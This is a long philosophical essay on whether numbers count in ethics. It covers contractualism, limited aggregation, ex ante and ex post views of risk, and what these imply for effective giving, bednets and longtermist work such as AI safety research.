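Donors could also aim at justice directly. In "Effective Justice", Crisp and Pummer identify a minimal philosophical view behind effective altruism, then set out a parallel view for a possible movement that would promote justice as effectively as limited resources allow. They hold that our moral reason to promote justice does not diminish as we promote more of it. On this view, someone who has helped free nine wrongly convicted prisoners has as much reason to help free a tenth.

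If that is right, people who care about justice should compare costs too. Suppose one legal charity could free two innocent prisoners for $100,000 and another could free twenty for the same amount. Someone who gave to the first, with no special tie to those two prisoners, would struggle to explain the choice as a concern for justice. The same reasoning challenges Gabriel's critics. An egalitarian who divides money between two villages should ask whether this is the best way to reduce inequality, because the gap between either village and a rich country is probably far larger than any gap the donor could create between them.

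Such a movement would find it much harder to decide what to measure. GiveWell can ask people how they would trade income against health, but there is no comparable way to decide how many cases of stolen wages are as unjust as one wrongful imprisonment. People also disagree about what counts as an injustice. A deontic egalitarian, who thinks injustice requires wrongdoing, would ignore a widow's poverty if nobody had caused it or wrongly failed to relieve it, while a telic egalitarian could consider it one of the main things to reduce.

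If effective justice aims to have as few rights violations as possible, the best plan might be to violate one person's rights to prevent five other violations, which many believers in rights forbid. Effective justice could avoid this problem by pursuing its aim only in ways that violate nobody's rights, the same limit that MacAskill and Pummer put on effective altruism.

Even with that limit, Sweatshop remains difficult. Suppose the new safety laws would prevent 20 deaths a year and cost 5,000 poor people their jobs. Someone who counted only violations of the right to safe work would fund the campaign and ignore the 5,000. A prioritarian would add up their losses, so enough lost jobs would outweigh the 20 lives. Anyone who thinks no amount of lost wages could justify letting a worker die has to reject that kind of addition, whether or not it gives extra weight to the worst off.

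## Contractualism and whether numbers count

Scanlon's contractualism is the best-known moral theory on which many small losses cannot add up to outweigh one person's large loss. This follows from how it tests whether an act is wrong.

### How the test works

Jussi Suikkanen's book *Contractualism* sets out the test in detail. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Compare a principle that permits the act with one that forbids it.
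2. Work out how each person's life would go if people generally followed each principle, and what burdens it would place on them.
3. Let each person object to a principle because of their own burdens. Nobody may object on behalf of a group. Nor may anyone object that a principle permits wrong acts, because the test is meant to establish which acts are wrong.
4. Find the strongest objection to each principle, and compare these objections in pairs. The principle whose strongest objection is weakest is the one that nobody can reasonably reject.

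Suikkanen imagines an act that mildly amuses the person who does it and does trivial harm each time, but seriously harms anyone who suffers it repeatedly. Those people have a serious objection to any principle that permits the act, while nobody would lose more than a little amusement if it were forbidden. So the act is wrong, however many people would have enjoyed doing it.

Scanlon's best-known example is Transmitter Room. During the World Cup final, a technician called Jones touches exposed wires in the broadcasting equipment. He can't free himself and is getting very painful electric shocks. You can rescue him by switching off the equipment, but millions of viewers would miss ten minutes of the match.

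Suppose Jones would lose 100 units of wellbeing if you left him there, and each viewer would lose 0.001 units if you switched off the match. With 100 million viewers, the audience's losses add up to 100,000 units, so a utilitarian who accepted these figures would leave the match on. A contractualist compares Jones with one viewer at a time. As the research organisation Rethink Priorities explains in *If contractualism, then AMF*, a viewer's only objection to a principle requiring the rescue is that they would miss ten minutes of football. Jones has a far stronger objection to any principle that lets you leave him there. The viewers can't pool their objections, so contractualism requires you to rescue him however many people are watching.

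Parfit doubted that our judgements in such cases depend on refusing to add. In an example described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person called Blue faces 100 days of pain and many others face 10 days each. If you could help either Blue or the others, most people would help Blue. Now suppose that everyone faces 100 days, and you can either spare Blue all 100 or spare everyone 10. Blue's claim is still the strongest, so pairwise comparison favours Blue even against a million people. Parfit thought this was clearly wrong. He concluded that we favour Blue in the original case because Blue would otherwise be much worse off than the others, which is a prioritarian reason.

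Giving priority to the worse off can't fully explain the judgment that we should rescue Jones in Transmitter Room. A prioritarian who multiplied Jones's loss by 100 would still add up the viewers' losses, and the total for 100 million viewers would outweigh his.

### Taurek's challenge

If you can't add up different people's claims, it isn't obvious that you should save five people rather than one. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) denies that you have to. He imagines owning a life-saving drug. David, whom he knows and likes, needs all of it to survive, while five other people need a fifth each. Taurek thinks he could give David the whole supply without doing wrong. But he argues that liking someone can't cancel a serious obligation, such as a contract to give the five the drug. Since he may favor David when there is no contract, he infers that he has no obligation to save the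 five in that case.

Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to David, and that someone urges him to give it up because five deaths would be worse than one. David asks, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him, and each of the five would lose only one life. Taurek thinks David wrongs nobody by keeping the drug, and that another owner who cared more about David would wrong nobody by giving it to him. If Taurek had no preference, he would toss a coin to give all six people the same chance.

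Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, points out that this reasoning leads to a more radical conclusion than Taurek admits. Suppose you could easily save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek would allow the second stranger to save his own arm if the choice were his. If you may do whatever he may do, you may save his arm and let the other stranger die, which few people would accept. The obvious difference is that he would be giving up his own arm and you would not. So David's permission to keep his drug doesn't show what someone else should do with theirs.

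### Breaking the tie

Suppose the tide has cut off five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before they drown. All six have equal claims to be rescued, so comparing their claims in pairs favors neither rock.

Kamm and Scanlon argue that the lifeguard should still save the five. If Lena is alone on one rock and Marc is alone on the other, their claims balance, so the lifeguard may toss a coin. If Nia is on Marc's rock too and the lifeguard still tosses a coin, her presence has made no difference. She can object, on her own behalf, to a principle that treats her life as if it were not at stake. Her claim therefore breaks the tie, and the same reasoning applies to each further swimmer.

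Michael Otsuka objected that this argument covertly relies on adding claims together. Nia's claim is only as strong as Lena's, so those two would also tie if compared alone. Nia breaks the tie only because Marc is already on her side, so Lena loses to the two of them together. A defender can admit this and still deny that Marc and Nia have a single larger claim. Marc's claim balances Lena's because it is equally strong. One viewer's ten minutes of football can't balance Jones's pain, so there is no tie for the other viewers to break. A defender who replies this way keeps the verdict in Transmitter Room but concedes that the choice depends on more than comparing one person's claim with another's.

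A lottery raises a further difficulty. The lifeguard could draw one of the six swimmers' names at random and go to that swimmer's rock.

| Method | Chance for each of the five | Chance for the one | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Draw a name | 83% | 17% | 4.3 |
| Save the larger group | 100% | 0% | 5 |

Each swimmer's name improves the chances of everyone on their rock, so nobody could complain that the draw ignored them. Nia's objection therefore counts against the coin toss but not the draw. Suikkanen's account of Scanlon's test avoids the draw with an extra rule. If the strongest objections to two principles are equally serious, the rule favours the principle to which fewer people can make that objection. This gives the right answer, but it builds the importance of numbers into the test.

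### Letting some weaker claims count

The tie-breaking argument applies only to equal claims. Suppose you must choose between letting one person suffer agony for 100 years and letting a million people suffer it for one day less. The one person's claim is slightly stronger, so there is no tie to break. A contractualist might treat the claims as equal, but an extra day of agony is a serious burden even for someone who has already suffered for decades.

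Rethink Priorities tries to extend the tie-breaking argument to unequal claims. In its example, you can save either Nora from death or some number of other people from paraplegia. With one person on the other side, you should save Nora. A second person could object if you acted as though they weren't there, so you should give them some weight, such as by holding a lottery that strongly favours Nora. With enough people, you have to save them instead. But the first person's claim never balanced Nora's, so the second person's claim has no tie to break. If enough weaker claims can defeat hers, they must be adding up in some way.

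Limited aggregation openly accepts this. It is the view that many weaker claims can outweigh a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version with five parts, which Tomlin (2017) sets out in *On Limited Aggregation*:

1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Two claims compete if you can't satisfy both.
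3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. You should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, from paraplegia 40 and from a mild headache 0.001, and that a claim counts only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim. Two people facing paraplegia have a total of 80, so you save one person from death instead. Three have a total of 120, so you save the three. A billion headaches would total a million, but none of them counts because each is far below the cut-off of 25.

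Voorhoeve bases the cut-off on what people may prefer for themselves. As Hart (2024) puts the idea in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, it would be wrong for someone to prefer keeping their own finger to saving another person's life. Kamm argues instead that even considering such small losses would disrespect a person who is dying.

### From one death to ten billion headaches

Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that a series of small steps leads from deaths to headaches. In this version of his chain, each harm is milder than the one before but affects 100 times as many people.

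| Harm | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Death | 1 |
| Paralysis | 100 |
| Loss of a hand | 10,000 |
| Broken leg | 1 million |
| Sprained ankle | 100 million |
| Mild headache | 10 billion |

At each step, it is plausible that the milder harm to more people is worse overall. If this is true at every step, and if "worse than" is transitive, then ten billion headaches are worse than one death. "Worse than" is transitive if, whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is also worse than C.

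One could reject a step in the chain by claiming that a single death is worse than any number of lesser harms. Norcross doubts that anyone can seriously believe this when the alternative to that death is the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. He finds rejecting a later step even less plausible.

Another response is to reject transitivity, but this creates a problem for consequentialists. Norcross imagines a trolley driver who must choose between causing one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Whatever the driver chooses, another option would have been better.

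Contractualists have a third response, because Norcross's chain is about which outcomes are worse and their theory is about what people may do. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) describes a bystander who can either stop a train, making its passengers late, or let it kill an unconscious man on the track. Enough late passengers might be a worse outcome than his death, but the bystander must still stop the train.

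Norcross could restate the chain in terms of whom to save, but Tomlin argues that even a utilitarian's choices between pairs of options need not be transitive. Suppose a utilitarian must award a prize. The spectators would be happiest if A won, less happy with B and least happy with C, but C would be devastated to lose to A in particular. The utilitarian might then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

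Norcross also thinks people already accept trading lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, but most people don't think the government is obliged to impose one. In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998), he argues in two steps that one death is better than five million day-long headaches. First, it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since that risk would kill five of them on average. Second, it is better for them to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day. Both arguments depend on small risks of death, and a contractualist may think that a person facing a tiny risk has a much weaker claim than someone who will certainly die.

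### When extra claims reverse a choice

Tomlin was willing to accept limited aggregation until he considered groups whose members have claims of different strengths. He assumes that severe impairment is relevant to death, and that mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. He also assumes that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment.

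A lifeboat crew is on its way to save 100 people from mild impairment instead of ten others from severe impairment. The crew then learns that the larger group also includes a dying person. That person now has the strongest claim, so the 100 mild impairments become irrelevant. The ten severe impairments outweigh the one death, so the crew has to turn the boat round, and the larger group has become less worth saving because a dying person was added to it.

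Limited aggregationists could avoid this by comparing each claim only with claims on the other side. But suppose ten severe impairments only just outweigh one death. Then one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person's side, and a billion people facing mild impairment join the other. The one person's claim counts because it is compared with severe impairments, while the billion claims don't count because they are compared with a death. So the choice could switch to helping the two people.

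Another approach is to match claims against each other in turn. Once enough relevant claims outweigh a death, the death no longer prevents weaker claims from counting. This avoids both of Tomlin's reversals, but the result can depend on which claims you match first. Horton (2018) argues in *Always Aggregate* that every version of limited aggregation leads to one of two unacceptable results.

Hart illustrates the argument with four harms: death, paraplegia, loss of a limb and loss of a finger. Two cases of any harm count as much as one case of the next worse harm, and a claim is relevant to claims up to two levels above it. Suppose you can save one person from death or 1,000 people from losing a finger. Losing a finger is three levels below death, so the 1,000 claims aren't relevant and you save the life. Then 100 people who will each lose a limb join the dying person's group, and five such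 people join the other group.

If you first match the death against the five lost limbs, the limbs outweigh it, because four would equal a death. The fingers can now count, and 1,000 fingers outweigh 100 limbs. So you abandon the dying person's group, even though it gained 20 times as many people as the other. Hart agrees that this result is unacceptable.

He proposes matching each claim with the relevant claims closest to it in strength. The five limbs on one side then match limbs on the other. Nothing outweighs the death, so you save the dying person's group. But this rule leads to Horton's other result.

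| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 | Hart's rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 death | 5 limbs | Option 2 |
| Separate | 100 paraplegias | 1,000 fingers | Option 2 |
| Combined | 1 death and 100 paraplegias | 5 limbs and 1,000 fingers | Option 1 |

In the combined choice, the limbs match the paraplegias, nothing outweighs the death and the fingers don't count, so the two groups that lost separately win together. Simply adding up the harms avoids this problem. If a finger counts for 1, a limb for 2, paraplegia for 4 and death for 8, option 2 wins all three choices, by 10 to 8, 1,000 to 400 and 1,010 to 408.

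Horton imagines two pairs of buttons, one pair for each separate choice. If you had to press one button at a time, you would save the five limbs and then the 1,000 fingers. If your arms were long enough to press two buttons at once, you could save the other two groups instead. Hart replies that the length of your arms makes no difference, because the choices are independent either way. In the combined case, by contrast, saving the limbs means giving up the chance to prevent the paraplegias, so there is only one choice.

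This is a good answer to the button case, but on Hart's view a hospital could still change which patients it ought to treat by merging its wards. Tomlin thinks never adding unequal claims would be even less plausible, since that could mean letting a billion people become paralysed to save one life. But always adding them would require letting a person die to prevent a large enough number of headaches.

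### When donors need to add unequal claims

Many of the movement's comparisons don't depend on this dispute. A donor choosing between two malaria programmes is comparing the same kind of harm, children's deaths, and the tie-breaking argument favours preventing more of them. Preventing 40 cases of blindness instead of training one guide dog is also fairly easy to justify, because each person who would go blind has at least as strong a claim as the person who would get the dog.

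Clubfoot is a harder case, because GiveWell rates correcting it in eight children about as highly as preventing two deaths from malaria. Someone who never adds unequal claims would prevent the deaths. A limited aggregationist must first decide whether a lifetime of clubfoot is serious enough to be weighed against death. If GiveWell's weights of 30 for correcting clubfoot and 116 for preventing a death measured the strength of claims, clubfoot would just pass a cut-off of one quarter.

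Small income gains would almost certainly fail that test. On the same weights, someone whose consumption doubles for a year gains less than 1% as much as a young child whose life is saved. Excluding such gains rarely affects the choice between nets and cash, because nets score far higher in GiveWell's model even when income gains are counted in full. The dispute would matter more for a programme that raised incomes cheaply enough to compete with nets.

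Larger income gains are different because contractualists can add up benefits within one person's life. Tomlin notes that a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be serious enough to weigh against a death even if no single ailment is. If every year counted equally, doubling one person's consumption for 30 years would be worth 30 units on GiveWell's scale, the same as preventing clubfoot. A limited aggregationist therefore has a reason to prefer lasting gains for a few people to brief gains for many, even when the totals are the same.

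It is also unclear how to apply limited aggregation to a budget. Tomlin imagines a hospital with $1 million and three groups of patients:

- one dying person, whose treatment costs $500,000;
- 40 people facing severe impairment, at $25,000 each;
- 10,000 people facing mild impairment, at $100 each.

One approach is to start with the strongest claim and ask whether the money needed to meet it would do more good for people with weaker relevant claims. The $500,000 needed to save the dying person could prevent 20 severe impairments, which outweigh one death. The other $500,000 could prevent either 20 more severe impairments or 5,000 mild ones, and the 5,000 mild ones outweigh the 20 severe ones. The hospital therefore lets someone die while spending half its budget on mild impairments, which are supposed to be irrelevant to death.

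A foundation that funds both malaria nets and cash transfers faces the same problem, because it could have spent the cash on nets. A limited aggregationist may think that money that could save a life should never be spent on small income gains. On that view, the foundation should fund all the affordable life-saving programmes it can find before giving any cash. But a net only slightly lowers each child's risk of dying, and contractualists disagree about how strong a claim this small reduction gives each child.

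## What contractualism says about small risks, bednets and the far future

Most children who receive a bednet would have survived without it. On GiveWell's figures for Nigeria, a net lowers a young child's risk of dying by about 1 in 220. Contractualists can measure the child's claim to a net in two ways. On the ex ante view, they judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand, so the child's claim is only 1/220 as strong as it would be if death were certain without a net. On the ex post view, they judge the policy by what happens to the people it turns out to affect. Nets for 22,000 such children would save about 100 of them, and each of those 100 has a full-strength claim, even though nobody knows who they are.

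### A vaccine for a million children

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case that Suikkanen (2019) discusses in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless the government gives them all one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child's life, but the virus will still paralyse one of each child's legs. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying.

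Suppose that a child would lose 100 units of wellbeing by dying and 10 by having a paralysed leg. Each child's expected loss is 10 units with vaccine 1 and only 0.1 with vaccine 2, so on the ex ante view every child has a claim to vaccine 2. On the ex post view, the strongest claims belong to the thousand or so children who would die after receiving vaccine 2. Each of them would be 90 units better off with vaccine 1, while no other child would be more than 10 units worse off. Because claims are compared in pairs, the ex post view requires vaccine 1, even though it leaves a million children with a paralysed leg and most people would choose vaccine 2.

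Frick also imagines a child called Clara who faces the same choice alone. It would make sense for her to take vaccine 2, and if she were unlucky she would have no grounds for complaint. Frick doesn't see why this should change when a million children take the same gamble, just because it is then almost certain that somebody will lose.

### When nobody knows who the victim is

The ex ante view has trouble with harms that will certainly happen to somebody. In a case that Suikkanen takes from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, a hundred labourers are about to till a field with an unexploded mine in it, which one of them will certainly hit. Only you can remove the mine, but going out in bad weather would give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury from the mine. Each labourer has a 1% risk of that injury, so ex ante each has a claim only a tenth as strong as yours. On this view you may therefore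 stay in bed, although you know someone will suffer much worse harm as a result. Moreau objects that not knowing who the victim will be is no reason to discount their claim.

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view for another reason. It seems to allow a rule that lets doctors pick a few people at random for painful and dangerous experiments. Such a rule might improve everyone's prospects, because each person would probably benefit from the research and probably never be picked. Scanlon had nevertheless come to accept the view by 2013.

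A reader of Rethink Priorities' work on contractualism proposed a starker case on the movement's forum, in which you can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill a man alone in a field, and the other will kill 1,000 people somewhere in the world's large cities. If a billion people live in those cities, each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Ex ante contractualism implies that you should save the man and let the 1,000 die, because his claim is a million times as strong as anyone else's.

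This tension is familiar in public health, where the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that helping the people most at risk can conflict with saving the greatest number. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) argues that the ex ante view fits our intuitions about many such conflicts but perhaps cannot fit all of them. Rüger concludes that contractualists should amend the ex post view instead. Suikkanen tries to combine the two views, so that people can object both to the harms they suffer and to the risks they face.

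Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes a different compromise, which depends on whether the victim's fate is already settled. Suppose every way of stopping a deadly comet will harm someone. With one method, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, would lose his leg. Another would release dust that kills the one Californian, out of forty million, who has a particular genetic predisposition. That person already exists and would certainly die, so Steuwer gives them a full-strength claim even though nobody can identify them. If a random device picked the victim instead, no Californian would face more than a 1 in 40 million risk, and Steuwer would allow the government to use the device and spare Johnson's leg.

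Steuwer's view makes it hard to measure the claims of children who need bednets. A child's genes and general health may already partly determine whether malaria would kill them, but future mosquito bites may depend on chance.

### From Amy's risk to bednets

Rethink Priorities relies on the ex ante view to argue that contractualists should fund the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) rather than work on preventing human extinction. The argument has three steps:

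1. Contractualists should prevent a few grave harms that would otherwise be certain, rather than any number of tiny harms. Transmitter Room is an example.
2. They should treat risks the same way. Removing a large risk to one person comes before removing comparatively tiny risks of the same harm to many others.
3. Bednets reduce some people's risk of dying by much more than work on extinction reduces anyone's.

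The second step is the most controversial. To illustrate it, Rethink Priorities imagines that Amy has a 0.5 chance of dying within the next hour and 200 other people each have a 0.01 chance. You can remove either Amy's risk or the risk to all the others. Helping the 200 would save two lives on average, while helping Amy would save half a life. But Amy's claim is 50 times as strong as anyone else's, so Rethink Priorities thinks the ex ante view probably favours her. It allows that numbers can count when risks are nearly equal, so you could help 1,000 people who each have a 0.49 chance of dying instead of one person with a 0.5 chance.

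For people alive today, the third step depends on how much a donor can reduce the risk of extinction. Rethink Priorities mentions a reduction of one in ten thousand as a common assumption about what such work might achieve. Even if one donor could lower everyone's risk by that much, each person's claim would be only about 1/45 as strong as that of a child who needs a net.

Rethink Priorities discounts the claims of people who don't exist yet even further. It estimates that a man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and that a woman has about 350,000 eggs. Even if we knew who someone's parents would be, the chance of that particular person being born would therefore be less than one in a hundred million billion. On this reasoning, no possible future person has more than a minute claim to anyone's help.

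That discount is open to doubt. If a factory buries poison that will injure whoever lives nearby in 200 years, the victims seem to have a serious objection, and the fact that their parents might have had different children doesn't weaken it. A contractualist can therefore reject the discount and still accept the comparison for people alive today.

### One patient or ten lives

Readers of the forum post doubted that contractualism favours bednets. Suppose it costs $3 to protect one person from malaria, and every $5,000 spent saves one life. Each person's risk of dying then falls by 3/5,000, or 0.0006. With $50,000, a donor could protect about 16,700 people and save about ten lives. If the risks are independent, the chance of saving nobody is about 1 in 22,000.

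The donor could instead spend the $50,000 on curing one patient who would otherwise certainly die. On the ex ante view, the patient's claim is about 1,700 times as strong as the claim of anyone the bednets would protect from malaria. The donor should therefore cure the patient, although about ten other people will die as a result. The argument that favours bednets over preventing extinction also favours expensive treatment for an identified patient over bednets.

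The ex ante view could even discourage a donor from looking for better options. Suppose a donor is certain to help Ana but considers researching two other programmes, one that would help Ben and one that would help Carla. The donor has no idea which of the three will turn out best. Doing the research lowers Ana's chance of being helped from 100% to about 33%. She loses about 67 percentage points, while Ben and Carla each gain only about 33, so her claim against the research is stronger than either of their claims for it.

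Bob Fischer, who wrote the post with an anonymous collaborator, suggested several ways to defend its conclusion. One is to compare only the options that a donor takes seriously. If those are bednets and work on extinction, the ex ante view favours bednets. But the answer then depends on what the donor happens to consider, and a donor who also considered helping the patient would have to choose that instead.

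Fischer also suggested that people have weaker claims to expensive help. If we divide the strength of each claim by the cost of meeting it, protection from malaria scores 0.0002 per dollar and the patient's treatment scores 0.00002. Protection now scores ten times higher, exactly the ratio of the lives the two options would save. But the donor is giving $50,000 either way, so the patient's treatment is no greater burden on them. The obvious reason to treat the patient's claim as weaker when treatment is expensive is that the money could help many other people, and that reintroduces aggregation.

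Another reader proposed that a chance of death, however small, should always be relevant to a certain death. A limited aggregationist could then add up the 16,700 small claims, which would together outweigh the patient's, and still choose bednets. But the same rule would weaken the case for bednets over research on preventing extinction, because a gift that lowered the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would save, on average, about 80 of the 8 billion people alive today.

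Steuwer also thinks it is a mistake to treat small risks of death as special. He thinks we should save a million people from missing part of a World Cup match rather than save one person from a 1 in 40 million risk of death. People accept risks of that size whenever they cross a road.

The ex post view provides a better defence. About ten people will almost certainly die without protection, so on this view there are ten full-strength claims against the patient's one, and the tie-breaking argument favours saving the ten. A contractualist who adopts the ex post view must still explain what to do about Frick's vaccines, where it gives the less plausible answer, and show that it doesn't support work on extinction just as strongly.

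### The case for strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's decisions. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill are its best-known defenders. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, begins with the number of people who might live in the future. Humanity could survive for a very long time, especially if it settled other planets. Curran reports that Greaves and MacAskill take 100 trillion as a very conservative estimate of the expected number of future people, and a quadrillion as a more reasonable one.

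They then add the moral premise that a benefit or harm matters just as much whenever it occurs. If we can also affect the far future in even slightly predictable ways, a tiny chance of improving it can be worth more than a large benefit now. Donors could try to prevent extinction or to make future people's lives better, for example by influencing how advanced AI develops.

Thornley's *Summary* distinguishes two versions of the view. The axiological version says that far-future effects are the most important part of how good our actions are, while the deontic version is about what we should do. Greaves and MacAskill connect the two by arguing that any plausible moral theory must give special weight to very high stakes. For instance, when a natural disaster threatens millions of people, it can be right to override minor moral rules that normally apply.

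Marina Moreno questions that argument in Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022). She defends a strict view on which numbers never matter in themselves, and says it can still explain why disasters are so serious. Each victim usually has a great deal to lose, and therefore a strong claim. People who don't yet know where a disaster will strike could also agree to a policy of rescuing the larger group, because it would give each of them a better chance of survival.

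Moreno doesn't think the second explanation works for future generations. People alive today know they are not among the trillions who may come later, so a policy that favoured the larger group would not improve their prospects.

### Ten patients and a hundred million people at risk

Curran argues that even if strong longtermists are right about which actions do the most good, contractualists will usually have to help people now. She imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can afford only one of two projects. He can pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly live with it. Or he can fund AI safety research for a country of 100 million people, each of whom faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. His donation would halve that risk, which would save 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as treating the patients.

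Ex ante, each patient's claim is about two million times as strong as that of anyone else in the country. To show that limited aggregation wouldn't change the result, Curran imagines that Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road. Crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will hit and kill him, but he clearly ought to cross. By Voorhoeve's standard of what people may prefer for themselves, small risks of death are therefore irrelevant when someone else faces nearly certain death.

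Curran argues that whether the ex post view favours saving an expected 50 people through research over saving the ten patients depends on whether the risks are independent. If each person might separately catch a fatal disease, about 100 people would die without Arthur's help and about 50 with it. He could then tell the ten patients that about 50 other people would have died if he had helped them instead.

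The risks in an AI catastrophe are linked because it either happens and kills all 100 million people or doesn't happen and kills nobody. The donation has only a 1 in 2 million chance of making a difference, so ex post each of the 100 million people has a claim against death, discounted to a two-millionth of its full strength. Arthur can't tell the ten patients that other people would have died if he had helped them, because he is almost certain that nobody would have.

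| What Arthur could fund | Lives saved in expectation | Chance of saving anyone | Strongest claim ex ante | Strongest claim ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for ten patients | 10 | Almost certain | Almost full strength | Almost full strength |
| Halving 100 million independent risks | 50 | Almost certain | 1/2,000,000 | Almost full strength |
| Halving one linked risk to 100 million people | 50 | 1 in 2 million | 1/2,000,000 | 1/2,000,000 |

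Curran's argument therefore supplies what the defence of bednets lacked. Malaria deaths are largely independent, so a large bednet programme will almost certainly save lives. On the ex post view those lives count in full, while a small reduction in the risk of extinction counts for very little. She also assumes that future people have claims just as living people do, so her argument doesn't depend on how unlikely any particular person is to be born.

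Someone could defend the research by comparing the harms first and discounting for probability afterwards. One death is obviously relevant to another, so the 100 million claims would be added up before being discounted, and they would outweigh the ten. Curran replies that this method would also make contractualists absurdly cautious. Suppose a new flight path would save many passengers time but create a minute risk that a plane will fall on an island's only inhabitant. Under this method, no amount of convenience could be relevant to the islander's death, so the flight path would be wrong however small the risk.

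Steuwer shows that treating linked risks this way has a drawback. In a variant of his comet case, the government can save Bob Johnson's leg by releasing a gas with a 1 in 40 million chance of killing everyone in California. The expected number of deaths is one, the same as with the random device. But the ex post view gives full weight to the one person the device is certain to kill and almost none to the Californians who might all die together. The ex post view therefore doesn't fully solve the problem for people who reject the ex ante view because it neglects statistical victims.

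Curran accepts the difference between independent and linked risks. She thinks expected numbers matter only as a guide to what we can reasonably expect to happen, and nobody can reasonably expect Arthur's research to save anyone. That describes his decision fairly, but it means that unless he is willing to add up people's claims, a small risk that 100 million people will all die together gives him no more reason to act than the same risk to any one of them.

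### The volcano and whole programmes of prevention

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers a case that makes her conclusion harder to accept. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a nearby city. An expensive engineering project would remove the danger, but the money could instead cure Donald, a dying patient in a distant city. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation. But because the residents' risks are linked, Donald has by far the strongest claim on both the ex ante and ex post views. Curran agrees that contractualism would be in serious trouble if it forbade governments to protect cities from volcanoes.

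She replies that governments should judge whole programmes of disaster prevention, not single projects. A project against one volcano will probably save nobody, but a large enough programme will almost certainly save someone. If a government funded 300 projects, each of which removed an independent 1% risk of disaster, it would have about a 95% chance of preventing at least one disaster. The people it saved would then have nearly full-strength claims ex post.

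The same reasoning could in theory justify a programme to prevent human extinction, but Curran thinks it would have to be impossibly large. If the risks were as small as the volcano's, a government would need about 6,000 projects to have a 95% chance of making a difference. It would need about 6 million donations like Arthur's, each with an independent 1 in 2 million chance of making a difference.

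Curran identifies two problems with her reply. The first is that a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth funding, but its beneficiaries' claims would still be weaker than Donald's. Limited aggregation could solve this, because a 70% chance of being saved is close enough to certainty for the claims to be added together. The second is that officials could justify a useless project by attaching it to a successful programme, if nobody else had a comparable claim to the money.

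She therefore offers a second reply, which applies to single projects. Engineers know how to make buildings that survive earthquakes, and over a long enough period there will probably be an earthquake, so the chance that their work saves lives rises as we look further ahead. But we don't know whether attempts to steer the far future will work at all, and looking further ahead doesn't make them more likely to succeed.

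This reply favours reliable projects, whether their benefits come soon or much later. A dependable system for deflecting asteroids might pass the test even if nobody needed it for thousands of years. Curran accepts that contractualists can support some long-term projects, and mentions leaving money in trust for future people as a possible example. She objects to projects whose value comes from a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

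Curran thinks a plausible theory should forbid letting a man die to keep a train on time, and should at least permit us to guard against catastrophes. She suspects that no theory can consistently do both, so she doesn't treat her argument as a clear victory for contractualism. Heikkinen also thinks the conflict is deep, and advises strong longtermists to argue against anti-aggregative views instead of adapting to them. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson argues that anyone who would reject longtermism on moral grounds, even if we had promising ways to help vast numbers of future people, faces severe theoretical problems. Wilkinson thinks it would be more promising to question whether we actually have such ways.

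### A high risk to people now alive

The conclusion could change if AI is a serious danger to people who already exist. Rethink Priorities concedes that work to prevent extinction would clearly beat work on global poverty, even for a contractualist, if the risk were high enough and a donor could reduce it enough. It doubts that most people should believe both conditions hold, because estimates of the danger vary widely and one donor's effect is likely to be small.

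The bednet figures give a rough idea of how large the effect would have to be. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about 1 in 10. Intergenerational Justice Review reproduces this estimate with a warning about how uncertain such numbers are. If a programme reduced that chance by a tenth, a person who would otherwise face the whole risk would become one percentage point safer. That is more than twice the protection a young child gets from a net in Nigeria. The comparison overstates the programme's benefit, because many people alive today will die of other causes before the century ends, and some of the catastrophes Ord had in mind would not kill everyone.

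This makes the answer depend on who is deciding. A net protects a child by the same amount whether a donor buys one or a million, but each extra dollar for AI safety adds to the protection of the same 8 billion people, so their individual claims get stronger as the programme grows. An ex ante contractualist might therefore advise a government to fund AI safety and a donor with $5,500 to buy nets. But if a million donors each bought nets on that advice, they might together neglect a programme to which everyone had a stronger claim.

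Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the usual case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. One reason this could be true for contractualists is the size of institutions' programmes.

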